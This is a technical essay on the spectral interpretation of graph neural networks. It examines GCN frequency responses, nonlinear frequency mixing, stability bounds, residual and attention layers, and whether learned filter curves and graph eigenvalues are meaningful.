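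The test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles, because every node in both has two neighbours. The ring has frequencies 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, while the triangles have only 0 and 1.5. But if all nodes start with the same value, the signal lies entirely at frequency 0 in both graphs. A filter multiplies it by g(0) and the nonlinearity keeps it equal across nodes, so the network never receives a signal at the other frequencies.

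The equivalence fails for some responses that are not polynomials. On a fixed interval, a polynomial can approximate any continuous curve as closely as desired, and Vasileiou and colleagues extend this to whole networks when all the eigenvalues in the data lie within one interval. The normalized Laplacian always meets this condition because its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, but the adjacency matrix A may not. In a complete graph with n + 1 nodes, where every node is a neighbour of every other, the constant signal is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue n. Applying the response sin λ to a constant signal that sums to 1 gives an output that sums to sin n. For a polynomial network with ReLU, the corresponding sum is a single polynomial in n once n is large enough, so it either stays constant or grows without limit. Since sin n keeps varying between −1 and 1, every such network is off by more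 than 0.4 on some of these graphs.

### The gains of a GCN layer

A GCN adds an edge from each node to itself before it aggregates. If D̃ holds the degrees after this step, and L̃ is the normalized Laplacian of the graph with its self-loops, the aggregation operator is

S = D̃^(-1/2) (A + I) D̃^(-1/2) = I − L̃

An eigenvector of L̃ at frequency λ̃ is therefore multiplied by 1 − λ̃, which is GCN's frequency response. On the three-node path, self-loops raise the degrees from 1, 2 and 1 to 2, 3 and 2, and the gains change as follows.

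| | Lowest frequency | Middle frequency | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency without self-loops | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain without self-loops | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frequency with self-loops | 0 | 1/2 | 7/6 |
| Gain with self-loops | 1 | 1/2 | −1/6 |

A negative gain reverses the sign of a component. With self-loops, the highest-frequency component shrinks to a sixth of its size and changes sign.

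The two Laplacians have different eigenvectors as well as different frequencies. The top-frequency eigenvector is (0.5, −0.71, 0.5) for L and (0.46, −0.76, 0.46) for L̃. This difference is small, but it stops S from being a filter relative to L. If the top eigenvector of L enters a GCN's aggregation step, the output is (−0.04, 0.17, −0.04), whose components are 0.08 at frequency 0 and −0.16 at frequency 2. About 21% of the output's energy is therefore at frequency 0, which the input did not contain. Over all inputs the mixing is slight. When S is written in the eigenvector basis of L, only 1.1% of the sum of its squared entries lies off the diagonal.

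If every node has the same degree d, then S = I − dL/(d + 1), so S is a filter relative to L with gain 1 − dλ/(d + 1). Among connected graphs, S is a filter relative to L only when all degrees are equal. Suppose S commutes with L, as every filter does. Then the frequency-0 eigenvector of L, whose entries are √degree, is also an eigenvector of S. S has another eigenvector with entries √(degree + 1) and eigenvalue 1. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, but two vectors with only positive entries cannot be, so both eigenvectors have eigenvalue 1. On a connected graph, S has that eigenvalue only once, so the two vectors are proportional, which is possible only if all degrees are equal.

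No citation network has this structure. Plotting GCN's curve over Cora frequencies computed from L therefore describes a slightly different operator from the one in the network. An exact description needs the eigenvalues of L̃ on the horizontal axis.

### Is GCN low-pass?

Researchers usually call GCN's aggregation low-pass. In *Spectral GNNs Are Neither Spectral Nor Superior for Node Classification*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept this conclusion but reject the standard argument for it, which they trace to Wu and others (2019). Wu and others proved that adding self-loops lowers the largest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. On the path, for example, it falls from 2 to 7/6. Jiang and colleagues object that this result concerns a Laplacian's eigenvalues, while "low-pass" describes gains. The order of the eigenvalues does not show how strongly a different matrix passes each component.

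The objection is sound against the argument as they report it, but the identity S = I − L̃ supplies the missing step by converting each eigenvalue λ into a gain of 1 − λ. A graph has an eigenvalue of 2 only if its nodes can be split into two groups with every edge running between them, and a self-loop joins a node to itself. All the eigenvalues of L̃ are therefore below 2, every gain is above −1, and only the lowest frequency of a connected graph keeps its full strength. The drop in the largest eigenvalue matters because, without self-loops, the path's highest frequency has gain −1 and passes at full strength, and the operator blocks only the middle one.

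So the direct derivation escapes the objection, and Jiang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that spectral theory cannot establish the low-pass claim. But the derivation establishes something weaker than "low-pass" suggests. The size of the gain, |1 − λ̃|, falls until λ̃ reaches 1 and then rises again. On a ring of six nodes, GCN's gains are 1, 2/3, 0 and −1/3, so the highest frequency is reduced less than the one below it. The effect is larger on a graph whose nodes form two groups, with each node joined only to nine nodes of the other group. The gain at the highest frequency is then −0.8, because each node has nine neighbours and only one self-loop. On such a graph, a single GCN layer preserves most of the contrast between the groups but reverses its sign.

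Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusion another way. They treat X, SX, S²X and so on as a sequence, with the number of hops in the role of time. In ordinary signal processing, adding each sample to the previous one is a low-pass operation because rapid alternations cancel. By analogy, X + SX is low-pass. But a GCN layer with the renormalization trick multiplies by S alone. This only moves one step along the hop sequence, and a one-step shift passes all frequencies equally. The analogy also concerns how values change from hop to hop. To infer how they vary across edges, we need to know which signals S preserves and which it reverses, which again requires the eigenvectors.

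They also argue that GCN is not a first-order Chebyshev filter, because its coefficients are 2 and −1 and the first-order expansion should have 1 and 1. But the expansion that Kipf and Welling start from leaves both coefficients free, so their choice of 1 and −1 before the renormalization trick is as valid as any other.

### What ReLU does to frequencies

A stack of layers is still exactly a graph filter if every layer is linear, but not if ReLU is applied between them. For example, three GCN layers without nonlinearities aggregate with S³, which has gain (1 − λ̃)³.

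The path's highest-frequency eigenvector is (1/2, −1/√2, 1/2). ReLU sets the middle value to zero and leaves (1/2, 0, 1/2), whose coefficients at frequencies 0, 1 and 2 are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The input was entirely at frequency 2, but half of the output's energy is at frequency 0, the lowest.

The reason is visible in the identity

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2

The x/2 part is a filter with gain 1/2 at every frequency, so all new frequencies come from |x|. For the eigenvector above, |x| is (1/2, 1/√2, 1/2), which is the eigenvector at frequency 0.

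This happens on any connected graph, not just the path. The frequency-0 eigenvector is positive at every node, so its dot product with |x| is positive unless x is zero everywhere. ReLU therefore adds a frequency-0 component to every nonzero signal that lacks one. If a single-channel layer applies a filter and then ReLU, and the filter lets through any frequency above 0, the eigenvector at that frequency comes out with a frequency-0 component, so the layer as a whole is not a filter. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of deleting them, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. For example, if it multiplies negative values by 0.2, it computes 0.6x + 0.4|x|.

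The proof shows that frequency creation must happen for some inputs, but how much occurs on real features has to be measured. A network whose aggregated values are mostly positive could behave almost like a filter.

### Why mixing frequencies might help

This mixing is an advantage in the theory that Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro present in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019). They study what happens to a trained filter or network when the graph changes slightly, for instance because its edges were estimated from noisy data. In their main illustration, every edge weight grows by the same small percentage. The eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix then grow by that percentage too, so a 1% change moves an eigenvalue of 0.1 by 0.001 and an eigenvalue of 100 by 1. A filter with a narrow peak at 100 would then miss the shifted eigenvalue.

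A filter that tolerates such changes must therefore have a nearly flat curve at large eigenvalues. Gama and colleagues express this as the condition |λh′(λ)| ≤ C, where h′ is the slope of the response and C is a constant, and call filters that satisfy it integral Lipschitz. *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the condition allows the response to vary less as λ increases. Near 0, the curve can be arbitrarily steep.

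For these filters they prove that a relative change of size ε in the graph alters the output, for an input of length 1, by at most about

2C(1 + δ√N)ε

where N is the number of nodes and δ measures how far the eigenvectors of the change are out of line with those of the graph. For a network with F channels in each hidden layer, the bound grows by a factor of the number of layers times F to the power of one less than that number. Two layers with 64 channels multiply it by 128. The other factors can be large as well: δ can be as high as 8, and on a graph of 1,582 nodes that makes the term in brackets about 319. Gama and colleagues themselves describe the bounds as quite loose.

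A filter whose curve is flat at high frequencies cannot distinguish those frequencies from one another. A nonlinearity helps by moving some of the signal to low frequencies. On the path, the eigenvectors at frequencies 1 and 2 both have a coefficient of 0 at frequency 0, so a filter that keeps only frequency 0 turns both into zero. After ReLU, their coefficients at frequency 0 are 0.35 and 0.5, and the same filter can tell them apart. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) similarly argues that a nonlinearity spreads a high-frequency signal over the whole spectrum, and a stable filter then picks up the low-frequency part. An AM radio receiver does something similar when it rectifies a fast carrier wave so that the wave's changing strength becomes a slow signal.

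The stability bound in this account is a theorem, but the claim that enough useful information reaches the low frequencies rests on an illustration in which one eigenvector passes through a nonlinearity. Some information is certainly lost. Reversing the sign of the path's top eigenvector leaves the coefficient at frequency 0 at 1/2, so the low frequencies carry the strength of the high-frequency component but not its sign.

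The illustration of instability also depends on the choice of matrix. Multiplying all edge weights by the same number leaves the normalized Laplacian unchanged, because the degrees are multiplied by that number too. Its frequencies never exceed 2, so the condition permits a slope of C/2 even at frequency 2. The theorem still applies to graph changes that do shift these frequencies, but the conflict between stability and fine discrimination is milder than the example of eigenvalue 100 suggests.

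Gama and colleagues tested the theory on film recommendations. Their graph joins 1,582 films by how similarly people rated them. Each of 583 users supplies a graph signal, and the task is to predict the user's rating of *Star Wars* on a scale from 1 to 5. A linear filter bank had a typical error of 0.84, a one-layer ReLU network 0.84, and a ReLU network trained with a penalty to keep its filters integral Lipschitz 0.83, all with a spread of about 0.15. The penalized network's output changed least when the graph changed, which supports the part of the theory about filters. The experiment gives no evidence that moving high-frequency information to lower frequencies improved the network's predictions, since the linear filters were about as accurate on the original graph.

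Gao and Isufi work from a related bound that includes the largest gain raised to the power of the number of layers. They add a training penalty that pulls each layer's largest combined gain towards 1. To measure the gains during training, they pass the graph's eigenvectors through each layer's filters and skip the nonlinearity. These gains are exact for the linear part of the layer, but if the theory of frequency mixing is right, they leave out the effect of the nonlinearity, which is an important part of what the network computes.

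### Channel weights can turn smoothing into sharpening

The weights W never move anything along an edge, so it is tempting to think that they cannot affect which frequencies a layer strengthens. That holds for a plain GCN layer before its nonlinearity, but not once the layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. Write Â for I − L, the aggregation operator without self-loops, and consider the linear layer

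X + ÂXW

Suppose first that W swaps two channels, a and b. The new first channel is a + Âb and the new second channel is b + Âa. Their sum is (I + Â)(a + b), so the layer smooths the sum of the original channels with the low-pass filter 2 − λ. Their difference is (I − Â)(a − b) = L(a − b), so the same layer sharpens the difference of the original channels with the high-pass filter λ.

No curve for the first channel alone can describe how it changes, because the change also depends on the other channel. Let a be (1, 0, 0) on the path. If b is also (1, 0, 0), the new first channel is (1, 0.71, 0), which is smoother. If b is (−1, 0, 0), the new first channel is (1, −0.71, 0), which is sharper.

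In general, when W is symmetric, each of its eigenvectors picks out a combination of channels that the layer treats independently. If the eigenvalue is w, that combination passes through a filter with gain

1 + (1 − λ)w

The gain is 2 − λ at w = 1, 1 at w = 0 (the signal passes unchanged), and λ at w = −1. The formula comes from Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), who also multiply w by a step size in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*. They describe positive eigenvalues of W as attraction between neighbouring nodes and negative ones as repulsion. They also prove that without the residual connection, the lowest frequency comes to dominate in a deep linear stack on a non-bipartite graph, whatever symmetric W it has.

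Di Giovanni and colleagues show that a layer can keep a fixed aggregation operator and still learn to sharpen differences between neighbouring nodes. This undercuts the argument by Chien and colleagues that fixed low-pass filters are inadequate for heterophilic graphs. On Squirrel, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia pages, Di Giovanni and colleagues' linear residual model with symmetric weights reached 51.0% accuracy, against 42.8% for a GCN. On Texas, a heterophilic graph with only 183 nodes, it reached 80.5% against 60.8%, and on the homophilic Cora the two were close, at 87.1% and 86.0%. They attribute the gains to the negative eigenvalues of the weight matrices. But a residual connection also carries each node's own features forward unchanged, which could help by itself where neighbours are a poor guide to a node's label, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

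For each dataset, they also divided the largest positive eigenvalue of the trained W by the absolute value of its most negative eigenvalue. They then compared the variation of the features, measured as xᵀLx divided by squared length, at the start and end of the linear layers.

| | Squirrel | Chameleon | Pubmed | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Positive eigenvalue relative to negative | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.43 | 9.58 |
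| Final variation relative to initial | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

As the theory predicts, the negative eigenvalues are stronger and the smoothing is weaker on the two heterophilic graphs. Yet the features became smoother on all four datasets, including the two where the negative eigenvalue was larger. A ratio below 1 is not enough for sharpening to dominate. The negative eigenvalue produces its strongest gain at the graph's highest frequency, and this gain exceeds the strongest gain from the positive eigenvalue only if the ratio is below that frequency minus 1. For Squirrel, that requires a highest frequency above 1.68. Over a few layers, the result also depends on how much of the input signal lies in each combination of channels, so the eigenvalues of W determine which behaviour is possible but are not enough to predict what the layers do to a given input.

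Defenders of the spectral view have a good reply to the problem of channels, which is to use the matrix-valued frequency response of Vasileiou and colleagues. For the residual layer, that matrix is I + (1 − λ)W, up to the convention for rows and columns. It describes exactly how the channels mix at frequency λ, and the layer does not mix frequencies, so the description is faithful for every input. It also extends to stacks of linear layers, whose response at each frequency is the product of the layers' matrices.

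The matrix form also covers weights that are not symmetric. Suppose the new channels are a − Âb and b + Âa. No fixed combination of these two channels has its own response curve, because W is a quarter-turn rotation and has no real eigenvectors. The response matrix still exists, and it multiplies the combined energy of the two channels at frequency λ by 1 + (1 − λ)². On the path the factors are 2, 1 and 2, so this layer strengthens the lowest and highest frequencies and leaves the middle one unchanged.

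The reply requires a longer description, since a residual layer with 32 channels has 1,024 curves. If W is symmetric, its 32 eigenvalues and their channel combinations contain the same information, but a reader still has to know which combinations the later layers use. The reply also holds only up to the first nonlinearity. ReLU acts on individual channels rather than on combinations of them, so it mixes both the frequencies and the combinations that had separate curves.

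### Attention layers are not filters

On a connected graph with unequal degrees, the aggregation operator of a graph attention network is itself not a graph filter. It averages over each node and its neighbours with positive weights, and no matrix that does this commutes with L.

To see why, suppose that one did. It would have to multiply the frequency-0 eigenvector, whose values are the square roots of the degrees, by a constant. At a node of the highest degree, an average of nearby values cannot exceed the node's own value, and at a node of the lowest degree it cannot be smaller, so the constant must be 1. The average at a highest-degree node then equals the maximum value, which is possible only if all the node's neighbours also have the highest degree. The same applies to their neighbours, and so on through the graph, so every node must have the same degree.

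Measuring frequencies with the matrix I − D^(-1)A could avoid this obstacle, but it would not help with unequal attention. Averaging preserves constant signals, which have frequency 0 for this matrix. Suppose instead that on the path each end node splits its attention equally between itself and the middle node, while the middle node gives 0.6 to the left end and 0.2 each to itself and the right end. The frequency-1 eigenvector (0.71, 0, −0.71) then becomes (0.35, 0.28, −0.35), whose components at the frequencies of L are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.2, so the layer has created two new frequencies without any nonlinearity after the aggregation.

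If the features change so that the middle node favours the right end by the same amount, the two new components swap signs. The trained weights and the graph are the same in both cases, so no single response, even a matrix-valued one, describes the layer. Freezing the attention matrix at one input gives a linear map that we can analyse, but it would not predict how the layer's output changes with its input, because changing the input also changes the attention weights.

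A looser spectral interpretation may still hold. Vasileiou and colleagues say that message-passing networks can be viewed as data-dependent low-pass operators with only an implicit spectrum. Averaging does smooth in one sense, since a node's new value always lies between the smallest and largest of the values it averages. This bound does not require a frequency response.

By symmetry, every polynomial filter turns the signal (0, 1, 0) on the three-node path into one with equal values at the two ends. But an attention layer can send most of the middle node's value to the left and little to the right if its other channels distinguish the ends. *Beyond Oversquashing* (Nagar, Lin and Levie, 2026) argues that standard spectral networks generally spread a signal around its starting place instead of carrying it to a chosen destination. Its example is an enzyme in which a molecule binds at one site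 and changes the behaviour of a distant site, so a network predicting the effect has to move information from the first site to the second.

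## Proofs: whether the filter curve is unique and whether its frequencies mean anything

A graph filter's gains are defined only at the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian L. A continuous response curve from 0 to 2 assigns values between those eigenvalues, and many different curves often fit the same gains. Some researchers also deny that the eigenvalues should be called frequencies.

### One operator, many curves

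As the transfer test illustrated, different curves can give the same operator on the three-node path. For example, the responses 2 − λ and 2 − λ + 5λ(λ − 1)(λ − 2) do so, although their values at λ = 0.5 are 1.5 and 3.375. They give different operators on a triangle, which has eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5. At frequency 1.5, the first response has a gain of 0.5, so it halves the differences between nodes. The second has a gain of −1.375, so it reverses the differences and makes them larger.

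A trained network stores one particular set of coefficients, which determines what it does on the triangle. But training on the path alone gives no reason to prefer that set to the alternatives, so the curve between the eigenvalues is an accident of training.

The degree of the polynomial limits this ambiguity. Two polynomials give the same operator only if their difference is zero at every eigenvalue, and a nonzero polynomial of degree K has at most K zeros. On a graph with more than K distinct eigenvalues, the operator therefore determines a polynomial of degree K. *Improving Expressive Power of Spectral Graph Neural Networks with Eigenvalue Correction* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,199 distinct eigenvalues for Cora, so no two polynomials of degree 10 give the same operator there. Small graphs can have too few distinct eigenvalues for this. A ring of six identical atoms has only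 four, so for every polynomial of degree 4 or more, infinitely many others of the same degree give the same operator. Training on several graphs helps because the filter then has to suit the eigenvalues of all of them.

The height of the curve is arbitrary for a different reason. A linear spectral network computes g(L)XW, where X holds the node features and W the weights. Doubling g and halving W leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both, which turns the curve 2 − λ into λ − 2. The same is true of GPR-GNN if the step before the filter is a linear layer. Researchers should therefore put the curves of two trained networks on a common scale before comparing them, for instance by dividing each curve by its gain with the largest absolute value.

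The filter's gain is also ambiguous at frequencies missing from the input. On the path, the signal (1, 0, 1) has no component at frequency 1, so the gain there has no effect on the output. The gain is almost as ambiguous where the component is weak. Suppose a signal has energy 4 at frequency 0 and 0.01 at frequency 1. The filter 2 − λ turns it into an output with energy 16.01. Doubling the gain at frequency 1 would change that output by a signal of energy only 0.01, so training does little to constrain this gain. Wang and Zhang show in *How Powerful are Spectral Graph Neural Networks* that, with a squared-error loss, each frequency affects the curvature of the loss in proportion to the signal's energy there. A filter curve is therefore hard to interpret without a plot of that energy beside it.

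### Repeated eigenvalues

If several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, a filter must give them all the same gain. A graph with k distinct eigenvalues therefore fixes the curve at only k points, no matter how many nodes the graph has. Lu and colleagues found repeated eigenvalues in all ten benchmark graphs they examined, including these five.

| Graph | Nodes | Distinct eigenvalues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
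| Photo | 7,650 | 7,474 | 97.7% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,199 | 81.2% |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 3,272 | 62.9% |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 1,120 | 49.2% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 7,595 | 38.5% |

Many of the repeats are at exactly 1, and they come from a common pattern in networks, where two or more papers have a single link each, to the same other paper. Consider the signal that is 1 on one of these papers, −1 on another and 0 everywhere else. The two contributions cancel at the shared neighbour, so D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) maps the signal to zero. L then leaves it unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The middle eigenvector of the three-node path is an example. A paper with 50 such neighbours produces 49 independent eigenvectors at this frequency.

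Wang and Zhang seem to contradict this count, reporting that on average less than 1% of eigenvalues are repeated in ten datasets with the same names. The two groups probably counted different things. *Label Deconvolution for Node Representation Learning on Large-scale Attributed Graphs* (2023) describes the measure as a percentage of the distinct eigenvalues, so a value that occurs thousands of times would count once. On Pubmed, a few dozen values could then account for all 12,122 surplus copies. The count by Lu and colleagues is the relevant one for judging how much of a curve the graph fixes.

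Lu and colleagues treat repeated eigenvalues as a defect and remove them. They sort the n eigenvalues and replace each with a weighted average of itself and the corresponding point on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 2. This gives a polynomial more freedom to fit the data, but it makes the curve harder to interpret. With equal weights, the triangle's eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5 become 0, 1.25 and 1.75. The two eigenvectors at 1.5 can now have different gains, although nothing in the graph distinguishes them, and the result depends on which pair of eigenvectors the software returns. With the pair (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6, in that order, the corrected matrix gives the third node a weight of 1.17 on its own value and the other two 0.92, even though all three nodes occupy identical positions.

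### A curve for every set of labels

Wang and Zhang prove that a linear spectral network can produce any one-dimensional output (one number per node) if L has no repeated eigenvalues and each frequency of the graph appears in at least one channel of the node features.

The proof starts with weights W that merge the channels into a single signal with a nonzero component at every frequency. Such weights exist because each frequency rules out only the weights that cancel its own component, and a finite number of these exclusions cannot cover all possible weights. The gain at each frequency is then the desired output's component divided by the merged signal's component. Since the n eigenvalues are distinct, some polynomial of degree n − 1 has exactly these gains.

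"Any output" includes labels shuffled at random across all the nodes, so some filter would reproduce even those perfectly. A curve that fits the labels is therefore no evidence that the labels have anything to do with frequency. With n free gains for n nodes, the curve may just re-encode the labels.

The proof also leaves the choice of W open, and different weights can give differently shaped curves for the same output. For example, let the two channels on the path be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the desired output be (1, 0.71, 0). Both of these networks produce that output.

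| Weights on the two channels | Merged signal | Gains at frequencies 0, 1 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | (1, 0.71, 0) |
| 3 and 2 | (3, 0, 2) | 0.4, 1, 0 | (1, 0.71, 0) |

A researcher would call one filter low-pass and the other band-pass, yet the networks make identical predictions on the only data they have seen. If the first channel changes to (2, 0, 0), however, the low-pass network returns (2, 1.41, 0) and the band-pass network returns (2.8, 1.13, −1.2). Each curve faithfully describes its own network, and a response test would distinguish the two, but we can't infer from either curve what kind of filtering the dataset requires. Chien and colleagues make this kind of inference when they say that GPR-GNN's learned coefficients help to determine the optimal filter for a graph. When training also adjusts the weights, there may be no single optimal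 filter.

With several outputs, one shared filter is generally not enough. Wang and Zhang prove that it cannot produce some outputs unless the feature matrix has as many linearly independent rows as there are nodes. Cora cannot meet this condition because it has more nodes than features, so each of its classes may need its own filter and its own curve. If a dataset did meet the condition, the weights alone could produce any output, even with a flat curve.

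None of the ten graphs in Lu and colleagues' count strictly meets the theorem's conditions, because all of them have repeated eigenvalues. The warning about overinterpretation still applies, because a filter of unlimited degree on Cora has 2,199 free gains, while Kipf and Welling's test has 140 labelled papers. The theorem also covers only outputs on one fixed graph, not whether a network can tell different graphs apart. *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum* (Hordan, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks supplied with spectral features can fail to do so even when no eigenvalue repeats.

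### Does exact interpolation undermine low-degree filters?

Jiang and colleagues use the last step of this proof to argue against spectral networks. On a graph with n distinct eigenvalues, exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 matches any given response. They conclude that researchers are wrong to call polynomial filters approximations, because the task is interpolation, in which every power of L matters equally. Yet in experiments, information from a few hops away consistently matters more than information from many hops away, and they take this conflict as evidence that the graph Fourier transform is a flawed foundation.

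The algebra is correct, but it describes polynomials far larger than the ones in use. Matching an arbitrary response exactly on Cora could take degree 2,198. For a low degree, "approximation" is the right word, and Wang and Zhang give a standard bound on the error. For a smooth response h, there is a polynomial of degree K whose error anywhere between 0 and 2 is at most

max |h^(K+1)| / ((K + 1)! 2^K)

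where h^(K+1) is the derivative of order K + 1. For h(λ) = e^(−λ), no derivative is larger than 1 in size on this interval, so a polynomial of degree 3 comes within 1/192, or about 0.005. The number of nodes doesn't enter into it. The response e^(−10λ) falls much more steeply. At degree 10 the bound is about 2.4, which is useless for a response that never exceeds 1, but at degree 20 it is about 0.00002. Gentle curves need few hops and steep ones need many, which is the usual story about polynomial filters.

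The powers of λ also do not matter equally in an exact interpolation. On the path, the polynomial that matches e^(−λ) at all three frequencies is 1 − 0.83λ + 0.20λ², and its coefficients shrink in magnitude as the power rises.

The success of short-range information is also consistent with the theory. The interpolation result describes what a filter can represent when someone specifies its gain at every eigenvalue, but a network is trained on labels for only some of the nodes. A filter flexible enough to fit those labels in many ways may do badly on the other nodes, so a low-degree filter can perform better even though it can represent less.

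The argument counts more strongly against the idea that a learned curve approaches the graph's one true response as the degree rises. At a high enough degree, the curve fits any labels exactly, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the solution is specific to one graph's eigenvalues. They also cite the BernNet paper for evidence that accuracy does not reliably improve with degree.

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral GNNs Rely Less on Graph Fourier Basis than Conceived*, offer a better explanation for why simple filters succeed. They argue that the limits on complex filters, though inconvenient in practice, protect stability and generalization (performance on data outside the training set). The theorem of Gama and colleagues supports the claim about stability, because its bound on the effect of changing the graph is larger when the curve is steeper at frequencies away from 0.

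*Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* derives bounds on the gap between training and test performance that depend on the network's depth and the polynomial's degree. On real graphs, the part of the bound that depends on the data correlates with the measured gap. This fits Guo and colleagues' claim, but the correlation does not establish that the degree causes the gap.

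### Are graph frequencies really frequencies?

Guo and colleagues' other argument concerns the eigenvectors. In ordinary Fourier analysis, each component is a wave that oscillates across the whole domain. When Guo and colleagues plotted eigenvectors on a three-dimensional mesh of a horse, many did not oscillate across the whole mesh. They conclude that the graph Fourier basis contributes less to the success of spectral networks than most researchers suppose.

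They also think that simple filters have hidden the problem. A low-degree polynomial with moderate coefficients gives almost the same gain to eigenvectors at frequencies 0.50 and 0.51, so it never isolates a single eigenvector, and researchers have had little reason to ask whether individual eigenvectors mean anything. This also partly defends the spectral view, because the curve of a filter that treats whole bands of frequencies alike can be informative even if not every eigenvector is a recognisable wave.

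Jiang and colleagues accept the conclusion about the eigenvectors but reject what they describe as Guo and colleagues' reason for it, a mismatch between continuous and discrete domains, because the discrete Fourier transform works on sampled sound. They blame the lack of translation instead. On a ring, translation moves every value one place clockwise, and the Fourier waves are the signals that this movement only multiplies by a number. A wave's frequency measures how fast it oscillates and means the same thing everywhere on the ring. Most graphs have no comparable movement. Multiplication by the adjacency matrix, which Sandryhaila and Moura call the graph shift, turns (1, 0, 0) on the three-node path into (0, 1, 0), but a second multiplication spreads the value to both ends, giving (1, 0, 1).

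Even on a regular grid, where translation exists, the eigenvalues lose information that an ordinary Fourier transform keeps. Suppose each pixel of an image has four neighbours and the grid wraps around at its borders. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, horizontal stripes of the same width, and a slower diagonal pattern that repeats every four pixels in both directions all have eigenvalue 1, so no polynomial filter can treat them differently. An eigenvalue measures how much a signal varies across edges, but not in which direction.

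*Spectral Graph Learning* (2026) goes further, calling graph frequency an analogy rather than a mathematically derived notion. It traces how researchers extended the name "Fourier transform" from waves to finite groups in 1988 and then to arbitrary graphs in 2013, keeping less of the original structure each time. This history is a good reason not to apply intuitions about sound to graphs. But the link between an eigenvalue and variation across edges is mathematically derived, since uᵀLu = λ for every eigenvector u of length 1. If "variation across edges" replaced "frequency" throughout, every calculation about gains would still hold, and only the intuitions about direction, periodicity and waves that extend across the whole graph would be lost.

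### Eigenvectors that occupy only a few nodes

The original case for the name also rested on observation. On a random sensor network, Shuman and colleagues found that eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues had more zero crossings, which are edges across which the eigenvector changes sign. But *Global and Local Uncertainty Principles for Signals on Graphs* (2016) points out that Laplacian eigenvectors can also have sharp peaks, so some resemble a signal on a single node. *Signal Representations on Graphs* (2015) found this concentration, especially at high frequencies, in two networks of scientific collaborators and one of Facebook friends. The two papers with one shared neighbour, described earlier, are an extreme case because their eigenvector at frequency 1 is zero on every other node.

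A large gain at a high frequency can therefore mean that a network amplifies differences within a few small groups of nodes. Readers who picture a pattern alternating across the whole graph may be badly misled, and they can't detect the mistake from the curve alone.

A small change to a graph can also greatly alter individual eigenvectors, as *Global and Local Uncertainty Principles for Signals on Graphs* shows by varying the weight of one edge in a path of 100 nodes. Low-degree filters are much more stable. In a triangle, making the edge between nodes 1 and 2 very slightly heavier makes (1, −1, 0)/√2 an eigenvector with frequency near 1.5. Making the edge between nodes 2 and 3 heavier instead makes (0, 1, −1)/√2 one. These eigenvectors differ substantially, but the filter 2I − L is almost the same in both cases. This instability is therefore a serious objection to interpreting single eigenvectors,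 but a weak one to interpreting a smooth filter curve.

### What the spectrum can still describe

Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the spectral view in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*. They argue that the spectrum is the natural way to explain smoothing, bottlenecks and communities. Smoothing depends on a filter's gains, as in their explanation of oversmoothing, whereas bottlenecks and communities depend on the graph's own eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

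Two triangles joined by a single edge illustrate both bottlenecks and communities. The second-smallest eigenvalue of this graph is 0.20. Its eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so it separates the two communities. If every one of the six nodes had an edge to every other, the second-smallest eigenvalue would be 1.2. The low value reflects the bottleneck, and Cheeger's inequality makes the connection precise:

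λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂)

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue. Each way of splitting the nodes into two groups has a ratio, which is the number of edges between the groups divided by the smaller of the two groups' total degrees. φ is the lowest such ratio. For the joined triangles, the split with the lowest ratio cuts one edge, and the degrees on each side add up to 7, so φ is 1/7, or about 0.14. The inequality places it between 0.10 and 0.64.

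A low-pass curve on this graph means that the filter preserves the contrast between the two triangles, and this holds even if the eigenvectors are not waves. Vasileiou and colleagues add that a designer can directly adjust how much of the contrast is preserved, for example by changing τ in the response e^(−τλ). A message-passing network without an explicit filter can do this only indirectly, through its depth, normalization and residual connections.

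The same small graph also provides evidence for the critics' view. Its eigenvalue 1.5 occurs twice, and the two eigenvectors can be chosen so that each is nonzero on only two nodes of one triangle. The gain at 1.5 therefore describes differences within the triangles, not how the triangles relate to each other. The examples in the defence mostly involve low frequencies. High frequencies can have an equally clear global meaning when nearly all edges run between two groups of nodes, as on the three-node path, but many graphs have no such structure.

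The defence is also mostly about graphs and linear filters. A small λ₂ indicates a bottleneck in the graph even if no network has been trained on it, and a community is useful for classification only if the labels follow it. If a trained network's curve implies that the network preserves the contrast between communities, that still has to be tested on the network itself.

Directed graphs, whose edges run one way, can lack the basis of eigenvectors needed to rewrite a signal in terms of frequencies. If the path has only the edges from left to middle and from middle to right, its adjacency matrix has the single eigenvalue 0 and only one independent eigenvector. Citations are also directed, so a filter curve for Cora describes a version of the data that ignores who cited whom. MagNet, a spectral network for directed graphs, encodes each edge's direction as an angle in a complex-valued matrix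 that has real eigenvalues and a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. But the designer chooses the size of that angle, and on graphs with cycles the frequencies generally depend on the choice.

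## Experiments with planted frequencies

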